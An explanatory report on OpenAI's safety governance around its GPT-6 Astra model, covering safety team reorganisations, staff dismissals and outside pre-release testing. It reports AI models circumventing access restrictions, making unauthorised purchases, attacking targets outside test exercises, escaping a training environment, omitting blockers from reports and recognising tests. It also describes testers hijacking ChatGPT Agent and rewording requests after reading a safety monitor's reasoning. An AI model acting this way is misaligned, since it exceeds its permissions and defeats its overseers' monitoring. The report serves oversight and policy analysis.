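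OpenAI also reported that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. The monitor in the simulation relied on that reasoning, so flags could have dropped partly because it missed more of the behaviour it was meant to flag. The simulation alone does not show how much of the drop reflects a real change in behaviour.

Astra also did better than Sol on tests that judge actions more directly. In one, the model runs into a restriction, such as an access error, and should respect it. Sol looked for a way round the restriction in 64% of cases and Astra in 19%. In a set of deliberately confusing office tasks, run with the instructions that customers get by default, Astra caused an unwanted outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase, 3.0% of the time, compared with 8.0% for Sol. Astra also generally did better on forbidden requests that combine text and images. It did slightly worse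 on hateful content, but the difference was not statistically significant.

OpenAI's most publicised test planted a shortcut in very hard hacking exercises, and Astra never attacked the shortcut. OpenAI put Sol's rate at 56% on 1 September and 55.4% in the system card, but at 48% in the launch announcement for what appears to be the same test. On 9 September, OpenAI expanded the card's warnings about what its alignment tests could not establish. The extra caution was welcome, but it came six days after the release.

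### Whether the rule held

OpenAI's best argument is that its process changed what the company did. OpenAI noticed the danger before release, published the finding within a day, delayed parts of Astra's development and accepted costly monitoring. Staff then wrote a Safeguards Report, the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation and leadership judged the safeguards sufficient. The published tests support the claim that Astra resisted misuse better than Sol and exceeded its instructions less often.

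But the framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, not just an improvement on the last model, and Astra was also more dangerous than Sol if those safeguards failed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, mostly compares the two models and does not specify how much risk would have been too much. The full Safeguards Report is private, partly because its details could help attackers, so outsiders can't check the most important judgement, which was that the safeguards reduced the risk enough.

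The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified standards for that level. OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that fell short of its new controls. Whether this complied depends on when the duty to halt began. OpenAI complied if the duty began only with the formal rating on 1 September, because it had its new controls by then. Its case looks much weaker if the duty began when it could no longer rule out Critical, because it was still deciding what the controls should be. The framework requires extra safeguards during development even for models "forecasted to reach" Critical, but it doesn't specify when a suspicion is strong enough to require a halt.

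OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. The 2025 edition lists detailed security controls for High models but none for Critical ones. In mid-August the company was still rewriting the framework, and neither the announcement of 1 September nor the release-day summary mentions a new edition. OpenAI therefore seems to have settled the standard for Critical models while preparing to release one. That is understandable when abilities develop faster than expected, but it removes much of the benefit of setting rules before there is a product to sell.

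The evidence that commercial pressure influenced the decision is indirect. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that by 11 September OpenAI had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 Pro plan because demand for Astra had stretched its computing capacity. This shows that a longer delay would have been expensive, but not that anyone cut the testing short. At a staff meeting around the same time, Sam Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary safety pause with rival companies.

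Apollo Research had only three days to test a near-final version of Astra for deception and sabotage. It found little misbehaviour, but cautioned that this was not substantial evidence either way, because time was short and the model often recognised that it was being tested. In simulated hacking exercises, the UK AI Security Institute saw Astra attack targets outside the exercise. OpenAI published both results and released the model despite them.

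Overall, OpenAI followed the procedure for releasing a Critical model, but interpreted the rule on developing one loosely. No outsider had the authority to rule the safeguards inadequate, and the people who judged them worked for OpenAI, which wanted to launch the model.

### A second escape and the new safety cases

OpenAI's controls on unreleased models failed again on 20 September, 17 days after the launch. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that an internal research model escaped through a gap it had found in the network filtering around its training environment, and that the kill switch failed. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October.

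The escape weakens OpenAI's assurances about development. When OpenAI restarted its large training run in August, it said new safety and security requirements were in place, but within about three weeks a model had found a hole in its training environment. The incident does not show that the safeguards on the public release failed, because the model that escaped was not the version of Astra customers were using.

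During this second pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, its guidelines for safety cases, the structured arguments that Google DeepMind had already used for Deep Think. The guidelines propose that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run at the frontier. They cover technical safeguards, how staff should run the training, and how to investigate incidents of misaligned behaviour. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants will be difficult. Each new level of AI ability can bring behaviour that engineers did not predict.

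A safety case for continuing a training run is also harder to write than one for a release, because testers can't yet examine the finished model. They have to argue about it using evidence from earlier versions.

Writing a safety case can still be useful because the company has to spell out what it is relying on. Suppose the case claims that a model can't reach the internet, that monitors would notice if it did, and that staff could then stop it. Engineers can try to disprove each claim separately before training starts, whereas a general statement that training is secure would give them much less to test. An escape like the one in September would disprove the first claim and show how much depended on the other two.

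### From research to staff to the public

On 18 November, OpenAI described a staged process in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model must now pass one review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before public release.

| Stage | Main protections |
|---|---|
| Research | Training in a sealed environment with no live internet access |
| Internal deployment | Alignment tests and close monitoring |
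| External deployment | Protections against misuse and misaligned actions on a large scale |

If monitors detect that a model in training has reached the internet, the system stops the work automatically. OpenAI can also order a research job to stop, and the model's output will cease within 35 seconds, according to a summary by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026). That speed is reassuring after a kill switch failed, but the 35 seconds start only when somebody gives the order. If the monitors still take up to 30 minutes to raise an alarm, as OpenAI's August target allowed, detecting a problem could take about 50 times as long as stopping the output.

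Much of this extends what OpenAI did for Astra, which also had to pass alignment tests before wider use by staff. Making the review routine is an improvement because the company no longer needs to invent it during an emergency. However, neither new review would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in or the September escape, because both happened during testing or training, before a model would reach the first review. The sealed environment has to prevent that kind of incident, and OpenAI now uses its strongest models to keep looking for ways out of it.

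OpenAI still decides whether a model passes these reviews. Two days earlier, it had announced that embedded assessors from four outside groups would examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring.

### The system card for GPT-6.2

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers new versions of Astra and Sol and shows more clearly than the first Astra card how OpenAI decided on its risk ratings. It puts the results for severe risks near the beginning, whereas the first card put them near the end, after sections on health advice and factual mistakes. It also separates the tests that OpenAI used to decide whether a model had reached High or Critical from those it ran for information only. Readers of the first card had to work out how much a test such as ExploitBench had counted towards the rating, given OpenAI's doubts about it.

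The results show less progress than those in the first Astra card. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. On two tests, though, it more often failed to mention that something, such as a missing file, had blocked its work. OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex greatly reduced these omissions, but developers who use the model in their own software may not include those instructions.

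The new model also showed more signs of knowing that it was being tested, according to passages from the card quoted by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. With the first Astra, OpenAI could exclude the tasks in which a model showed this awareness and still keep most of its data. If awareness keeps rising, that check will leave fewer tasks to compare.

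## OpenAI's safety teams and their reorganisations

OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra might be dangerously good at cyberattacks shortly after reorganising the staff who look for such abilities. In July 2026 its head of safety systems left, and its safety teams began reporting to an executive who also oversees research. At the end of that month, according to the Financial Times, the company disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies this. The company has reorganised its safety staff repeatedly since 2023, and many of them have spoken publicly after leaving, so outsiders know an unusual amount about their place in the company's structure and how much power they had.

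### The teams and their leaders

Dave Willner, OpenAI's head of trust and safety, stepped down in July 2023. According to techyes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023), the company gave up looking for a successor and divided the work among the Safety Systems, Superalignment and Preparedness teams. Two smaller teams later advised the company on broader questions.

| Team | Main job | What happened to it |
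|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Aligning AI that surpasses human intelligence | Closed in May 2024 |
| AGI Readiness | Advising on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for AGI | Closed in October 2024 |
| Mission Alignment | Promoting OpenAI's mission that AGI should benefit everyone | Closed in early 2026 |
| Preparedness | Assessing catastrophic risks and ways to contain them | Disputed since August 2026 |
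| Safety Systems | Making models safe to release | Under a joint head of research and safety since July 2026 |

OpenAI had promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023 to the problem its Superalignment team was working on, over four years. The promise did not cover later purchases, so if the company's computing power grew tenfold, the same amount would be only 2% of the total. Fortune later reported that the team never got its promised share. This seriously hindered the team, because alignment researchers need computing power to train and test models.

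The leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members into its other research groups. Leike, who later joined Anthropic, wrote that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products", as Fortune reported.

The advisory teams closed more quietly. Miles Brundage, who led AGI Readiness, resigned in October 2024, partly because of limits on what he could publish. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company transferred Mission Alignment's seven employees to other teams and made their leader, Joshua Achiam, chief futurist. Achiam had left OpenAI by August 2026. These closures probably had little direct effect on release testing, which was not the advisers' job, but they left fewer people responsible for questioning the company's wider plans.

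OpenAI's Preparedness team lost two heads in less than a year. OpenAI moved the first, Aleksander Mądry, to other work in July 2024. *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, an article in Obsolete, quotes a former senior employee who said Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role at OpenAI "who was empowered at all". His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had stepped down by April 2025. A spokesperson said that Sandhini Agarwal, who had been leading the Safety Advisory Group for two months, was in effect running all the governance work, including decisions about which protections a model needed.

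Frequent changes like these make it harder to hold anyone to a promise. Another former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were so "siloed" that it was never clear what OpenAI had promised to do, whether it had done it, or who was working on it.

### What changed in the summer of 2026

Johannes Heidecke took over Safety Systems from Lilian Weng in 2024, and his departure became public on 10 July 2026. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) describes a memo in which Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese. Her new title was Vice President of Research and Safety, and Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. OpenAI had now placed its safety organisation under a research leader twice in less than two years.

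The Financial Times reported in mid-August that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and assigned the team's subjects, such as biology and cyberattacks, to senior staff in existing teams. Constantin (2026) repeated this account in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* and added that nobody appeared to have lost a job.

OpenAI replied the next day: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." A spokesperson told Constantin that the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, who all reported to Jain, "our head of safety". Constantin added this reply to the article and acknowledged that The Next Web should have asked for comment before publishing. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

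Both sides agree that the work continues under different senior people in different areas, but they disagree about whether those people and their staff still form a team. OpenAI hasn't published the details that would settle this, such as whether the specialists share a budget, work from one plan or write a joint assessment. Jain manages all of them, but she is also responsible for the rest of the company's safety work.

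OpenAI's descriptions of its safety teams suggest that their structure changed. In February 2025, OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* described a single Preparedness team that identified, forecast and measured potential catastrophic risks. The August 2026 reply described leaders for separate subjects and did not mention a head of Preparedness. If Jain now also heads Preparedness, one fewer person can propose changes to the company's *Frontier Governance Framework*.

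Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, defended the reorganisation as a way to bring safety and security closer to research and model development. Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* relayed his comments from the Financial Times, along with those of an unnamed source who described "a bubbling sense of anxiety that they're not focused enough on the ball." OpenAI had also promised closer integration when it closed Superalignment in 2024.

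The reported change came soon after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The timing looked bad, but the break-in happened under the old arrangement, and a company has good reason to reorganise after a serious safety failure. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and the Financial Times reported that the company described the change as streamlining. Neither the planned share sale nor that description shows whether the new arrangement is better or worse at finding dangers.

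### A central team or specialists among the researchers

A central team's main advantage is that it can consider all the risks together. Suppose three specialist groups each accept a 1% chance that a release will cause severe harm in their own area. Each decision might look reasonable, but if the risks are independent, the chance of at least one such harm is almost 3%. Somebody has to calculate the combined risk and decide whether it is acceptable.

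Some dangers involve more than one field, so specialists can miss them. A cybersecurity specialist may know that a model can attack a network, while an alignment researcher knows that its reasoning is hard to monitor. The two problems are much worse together. Divided responsibility can also leave people unsure whom to contact, as X's safety staff were with Grok.

Specialists who work beside the researchers can also test early versions, learn about a change in training before it is finished, and suggest a different method while it is still easy to switch. A separate team may see the model only after managers have set a launch date. But access does not guarantee influence. The staff who felt uneasy about GPT-4o's flattering update worked closely on the model's behaviour and could not stop the launch.

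A separate, central safety team does not always have more influence. Preparedness was a separate team when it had to rush its tests of GPT-4o in May 2024, and it still existed when the unmonitored model broke into Hugging Face. Superalignment was also separate, but it depended on company leaders for computing power.

About a week after the reported change, OpenAI recognised that Astra might have Critical cyber abilities, which is some evidence that the testing still worked. This evidence is limited because cybersecurity now had its own leader, so the new arrangement should be best at finding this kind of danger. Staff may also have begun the tests under the old arrangement.

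Former employees complain more about the safety teams' lack of power than about their place in the organisation. Fortune reported that about half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff left in the months before August 2024, and that Mira Murati often had to settle arguments between safety researchers and the commercial team. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI. He also thought that the communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what researchers could publish. People who resign in protest are not a representative sample of employees, but their accounts are consistent with what happened to Superalignment's computing power.

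Banks and many other large companies deal with this problem by separating three jobs. Managers who run the business are responsible for the risks they create. Risk specialists advise those managers and challenge their decisions. Internal auditors check whether both groups are doing their work, and report to the board so that executives can't easily suppress their findings.

OpenAI has only partly separated research from safety oversight. Researchers and the safety staff who challenge them now work under the same executive, Glaese. She can settle disagreements quickly, but she also has to weigh research progress against safety herself. The Safety Advisory Group gives a further opinion, although company leaders appoint its members. According to OpenAI's 2025 update, the board's Safety and Security Committee could delay a major release until the company resolved safety concerns.

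The committee can use that power well only if it learns about problems in time. An auditor who reported to it could check whether testers got the time they asked for and whether a manager had softened their conclusions. Anthropic's yearly outside check of its procedures serves part of this purpose. With such an auditor, OpenAI could keep its specialists close to the models without relying so heavily on one executive's judgement. A small central group would still need to combine the specialists' findings.

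### The three dismissals

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety team. According to Sinkewicz (2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*), the Journal's sources said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI told CBS News that its investigation had confirmed that they broke its policies (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*).

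Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

All three denied misconduct in an open letter on 8 October, and each gave a separate account:

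- Korbak said OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Balesni had been working to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. According to the letter, he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.
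- Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her this access for recruiting and had not acted on her request to remove it. When she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she told the executive within minutes.

The researchers also denied giving material to The Information for its 1 September article, which reported concerns that the Astra model's design made it harder to monitor.

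OpenAI replied on 9 October that the three had committed a "significant breach of trust", and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) describes an internal memo in which a research leader praised their work and denied any retaliation. A spokesperson told TechCrunch of a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluation group. The company did not directly answer when TechCrunch asked which policies the researchers had broken.

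The spokesperson's wording suggests that sharing information with an evaluator was part of the case against at least one of them. This fits Korbak's account of what OpenAI told him, but does not show whether he broke a rule. The researchers wrote that internal policies "were being developed in real time" during the Hugging Face investigation, and that Korbak believed he was following them. He and OpenAI could have sincerely disagreed about whether he had gone beyond his job.

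OpenAI has some reason to say little, since the details may involve confidential research or private employment records, but it could name the policies without revealing either. No outside review had tested either side's account by 11 October, according to Bot Mutiny, so the public evidence can't show whether the dismissals were justified.

The dismissals could discourage other staff from sharing information with evaluators, even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. An employee who doesn't know what Korbak did wrong can't tell which conversations with an evaluator are safe, and the easiest way to avoid trouble is to share less. OpenAI could reduce this problem with written rules for staff who work with evaluators, covering what they may disclose and who can approve exceptions. The three feared that the company might use their dismissals to justify giving outside auditors less access, and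 they asked it to keep its promise to place auditors inside the company. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations, and less than six weeks later it announced embedded assessors from four groups.

The case resembles one from 2024. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that OpenAI had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on safety, and Pavel Izmailov, who worked on reasoning. Aschenbrenner later said, in an account discussed in thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, that the supposed leak was a document of ideas about safety and security. He said he had removed sensitive material before sending it to three outside researchers for comment, which he thought was normal practice at the company. If both his and Korbak's accounts are accurate, OpenAI had not made its rules on outside collaboration much clearer in the two years between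 the cases.

In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired a senior safety executive after she opposed plans to allow erotica on ChatGPT. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague. She called the accusation "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*.

### Legal protection for staff who raise concerns

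Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to disparage the company, and told them they might otherwise lose equity they had already earned, which was often most of their pay. The practice became public in May 2024 after Kokotajlo refused to sign. OpenAI then wrote to former staff that it had not cancelled anyone's vested equity, and that it would not do so or enforce the non-disparagement terms.

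In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and other developers published a letter asking for a "right to warn". They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated. They wanted employees to be able to raise concerns anonymously with a company's board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise.

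California's SB 53 gives them some of this. It protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a violation of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk even if the developer has broken no law. They need only reasonable cause to believe what they report. A developer may not punish them for such a report or use a contract to prevent it.

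Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share reports and responses at least quarterly with officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. If an employee sues and proves that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. This demanding standard helps employees because the company usually holds most of the evidence.

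SB 53 protects an employee's report only if it goes to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. It does not protect reports to a journalist or to an independent evaluator, the third recipient proposed in the 2024 letter.

SB 53 would therefore give Korbak little protection if OpenAI fired him only for how he communicated with METR. He describes those conversations as ordinary work rather than as warnings about a danger. Any of the three might have a stronger claim if they had first raised a covered danger with a manager and could show that this contributed to their dismissal. Korbak and Balesni, who investigated a serious incident, probably count as covered employees. Whether Wang does is less clear, because it depends on what she did as a programme manager.

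The EU's AI Act extends the bloc's general whistleblower rules to people who report breaches of the Act. These rules can also protect someone who goes public, for example if the authorities failed to act on an earlier report or the danger to the public is imminent. They are more likely to help OpenAI's employees in Europe than its researchers in San Francisco.

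## Tests by governments and outside evaluators before release

The developer decides which version of an unreleased model outside evaluators test, what else they see and how long they have. Evaluators such as METR therefore depend on contacts at the developer like Tomek Korbak, formerly METR's contact at OpenAI.

The developer usually keeps the model on its own servers and gives testers a private connection to it. The testers send the model prompts or set it tasks, then report any dangerous abilities or weak safeguards they find. The developer decides what to fix, whether the testers can try the repaired version, and when to release the model.

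### The British and American institutes

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, do much of the outside testing of models before release. Both were originally called AI safety institutes, and under those names they jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in December 2024. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* summarises the findings they published. By October 2026 the US body had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

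Neither the AI Security Institute nor the American centre has a legal right to demand a model. The institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes its work with OpenAI and Anthropic as voluntary, and as intended to help governments understand AI's risks and help developers make their systems more secure. The American centre had no law of its own in June 2026, when a House committee advanced a bill to establish it in statute and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Unless such a law passes, an administration can reshape the centre without asking Congress.

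### How the institutes attacked ChatGPT Agent

In 2025 both institutes tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on the web for its user. The American team looked for security flaws and found two new ones. Under certain conditions, these flaws let an attacker take remote control of the agent's session and impersonate the user, according to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon.

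To get past OpenAI's AI-based protections, the testers combined ordinary software flaws with an attack that hijacked ChatGPT Agent. The full attack worked about half the time. The testers had used the agent to help find the flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed within one business day.

A 50% success rate is very useful to an attacker, who can try the attack on many people. Separate tests of the software and the model could easily have missed the danger, because the attack needed weaknesses in both.

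The British team tested how well the safeguards on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 prevented biological misuse. OpenAI gave the team helpful-only versions of the models and let it read the safety monitor's reasoning, which can show testers why an attack failed. If the monitor blocked a request because it recognised the name of a virus, for example, they could try again without the name. The team found more than a dozen vulnerabilities. OpenAI responded by changing the product, improving how it enforced its policies and retraining its classifiers.

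Both institutes also tested Anthropic's defences against jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* says each examined several versions of its classifiers before deployment, on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Testing successive versions lets an evaluator check whether a fix removed a weakness or just moved it.

Comparing two teams' findings also gives an estimate of how many flaws remain. Suppose one team finds 12 flaws and the other finds 10, including 4 of the first team's 12. The second team found a third of the flaws the first team found, so its 10 are probably about a third of all the flaws, which suggests a total of 30. Together the teams have found 18, leaving about 12. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the flaws that are easiest to find.

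### Whether a government can stop a release

Neither institute can block a model. For example, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite the British institute's findings. However, other parts of the US government have restricted models.

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 creating a voluntary review system for frontier models. Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that national security agencies were to build a classified test of hacking ability, and that developers could ask whether an unreleased model qualified for review. The final order allowed 30 days for review, down from 90 in an earlier draft, according to the legal website Just Security. The order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), and states that it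 does not create a mandatory licensing system.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, describes the controls as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says the controls removed the public's access altogether. Both could be right if Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign.

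OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6, but on 26 June it limited the first release to a small group of partners at the government's request. The company said it did not believe this kind of process should become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From laissez faire to licensing* (2026). The administration reportedly gave OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch on 8 July. The government had influenced the release of two companies' models before it finished writing its voluntary framework in August.

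The Center for American Progress, a think tank that strongly opposes the administration, calls this licensing in all but name. It argues that after seeing what happened to Anthropic, OpenAI could hardly treat a government request as optional. Just Security argues that courts would quickly stop any permit system without a basis in statute. But a court can intervene only if somebody sues, and a company that has agreed to a request is unlikely to do so. As of late 2026, the government has no general legal power to approve models before release, but it can use export controls against a model and can pressure a developer into delaying a release.

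#### A framework nobody can read

The White House finished the details of its voluntary hacking tests by 3 August. An official did not immediately explain what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the White House did not plan to publish the framework. A source told Axios that the framework relied on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces".

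The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). That month the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for information about it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government then released 132 pages, but Marcus (2026) found that they revealed very little (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

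Some secrecy about the tests is reasonable, because a developer could train its model on a published hacking test, and attackers could learn from it. But this doesn't justify hiding which models the government reviews. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing the level of computing power or ability that triggers a review.

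According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), it was also unclear in October whether the framework stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the British institute could lose early access to American models. Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, is a critic of the system.

The American centre has lost some of its independence. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to TechNews' *美商務部 AI 測試機構首長請辭，川普 AI 政策再添變數* (2026). In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. By November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to an Associated Press story published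 by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The same story, published by PBS News as *AP sources* (2026), said officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

Closer ties could help the centre's findings reach decision-makers sooner, but they also make it easier for political staff to influence those findings. Outsiders can no longer compare the administration's decisions with published test results, as they could have with o1.

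### What testers are allowed to see

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes the kinds of access a developer can give testers. Testers with "black-box" access can only send prompts and read the responses, which sometimes include the model's reasoning. "Grey-box" access adds limited information about the model's internal workings, and "white-box" access exposes them fully.

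| What testers get | What it helps them find out |
|---|---|
| Ordinary interface | Whether they can get harmful answers past the safeguards |
| Version without safeguards | Whether the model has a dangerous ability that refusals or filters hide |
| Visible reasoning | Whether a poor answer reflects inability, refusal or deliberate underperformance |
| Word probabilities, or the right to retrain the model (grey-box) | How likely rare answers are, and what further training can bring out |
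| Full internal workings (white-box) | Whether the model has hidden behaviour that prompts don't trigger |
| Internal documents | What the developer has already tested, and whether its public claims match its results |

A model assigns a probability to each possible next token as it writes, and testers who can see these probabilities can calculate how likely it is to give a particular answer. Suppose a forbidden answer is four tokens long, and the model gives each token a probability of 0.1 after the ones before it. The chance of the whole answer is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000. Testers who can only read answers would have to ask about 30,000 times to have a 95% chance of seeing it. The calculation works only for wordings testers have thought of, so they still need to look for others.

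Testers can avoid repeating the developer's work if they have its documentation, but they often get very little of it. Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own results. METR would have learned much more from the results themselves.

Developers have good reasons to limit testers' access. Someone who can see the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words may be able to work out details of its design, and a leaked list of weaknesses would help attackers. Companies can reduce these risks by keeping the model on their own servers, giving testers temporary accounts and recording how testers use them.

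The paper groups these kinds of access into three levels. The first combines black-box access with basic information. The second adds grey-box access and a detailed description of the company's test methods, and the paper argues that developers could already offer it. The third includes white-box access, which the paper says no outside evaluator had yet tried on a closed model. These judgements are based on public information, so some evaluators may have had more access than the paper suggests.

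More of one kind of access does not necessarily make up for a lack of another. A tester with every internal document may still miss a hidden behaviour that only examining the model's internal workings would reveal. Testers also need time to use the access they are given.

### From months to days

Under the EU's Code of Practice, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most outside evaluations. Charnock and colleagues use a scale of access time that runs from none before release to more than 20 working days, and they found no frontier developer that appeared to have given more than 20. Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and a week or less with Sonnet 4.5.

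In a week, testers can run existing tests and look for obvious weaknesses. They usually don't have time to design new tests, adapt old ones to an unfamiliar model or rerun tests that failed for technical reasons. Long tasks limit testing further. GPT-6 Astra took 29 hours to produce its first working browser attack, so Apollo Research, which had three days with the model, could have run only two tasks of that length one after another. More computing power would let testers run several attempts at once, but they would still need time to study the results.

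OpenAI's own staff have faced similar limits. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had cut safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) says the report relied on eight people familiar with the matter. Some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, and one called the change "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again* adds that the short deadlines also applied to outside groups.

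OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating tests. This is a good explanation for some of the reduction, since an automated test can do overnight what might take people weeks. Automation helps much less with uplift trials, which need human volunteers, or with inventing new attacks. The American team's attack on ChatGPT Agent, for example, took people with expertise in several fields, even with the agent's help. A shorter schedule is therefore reassuring only if the developer can show that it still leaves time for this slower work.

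### Early versions and final versions

Giving testers more time can mean having them start before the model is finished. If they start four weeks before release and the developer keeps training the model for two of those weeks, half their work will be on a version the public never uses. Later training may add abilities or change how the model responds to harmful requests. If testers wait for the final version, they may have only a few days, and by then the company may have announced a launch date and promised the model to customers.

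According to Borgmann's *OpenAI Prioritizes Speed Over Safety in AI Race*, a short summary on a personal website, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI often ran tests on earlier versions of its models. These tests are still useful if the tested and released versions are very similar, but outsiders need evidence that they are.

Evaluators can run the long tests on an early version of the model and repeat a selection on the final version. The repeat can catch large changes but may miss small ones. Suppose the early model solves 40 of 200 hacking tasks, or 20%. If the results are independent, chance alone could easily move the final model's score by up to about 8 percentage points in either direction. A score of 24% would therefore not show whether the model had improved. Evaluators could reduce this uncertainty by running each task several times on both versions, but that would take longer.

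Developers can also schedule tests around what is likely to change. Testers can measure dangerous abilities on an early helpful-only version while the company is still building its filters, then spend the last few days attacking the finished product. Faults in filters or ordinary software may be quick to repair, as with ChatGPT Agent. A fault in the model itself may require more training, and the company would then have to repeat some of the tests.

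For testing on an early version to work, the developer has to tell testers what changed after they received it. The developer should also agree with them in advance how large a change would require more testing, because that decision is much harder to make fairly a few days before launch.

### Pictures, sound and video

Government testing has concentrated on severe misuse, especially hacking and biological weapons, rather than on particular kinds of content. The flaws the institutes found in ChatGPT Agent and in GPT-5's safeguards do not show how well a model handles a doctored photograph or a harmful spoken request. Red teamers recruited by developers have done most of the outside testing of pictures, sound and video before release, as with GPT-4o and Sora 2.

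Information about training data could help outside evaluators choose tests for these other kinds of content. If a developer told evaluators that its filters had missed photographs of dangerous laboratory work, for instance, the evaluators could concentrate on questions that include such photographs. Charnock and colleagues say developers could disclose how common potentially dangerous topics are in each kind of content, but they found no sign that any frontier developer had given outside evaluators that much detail.

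## Outside review of the developers themselves

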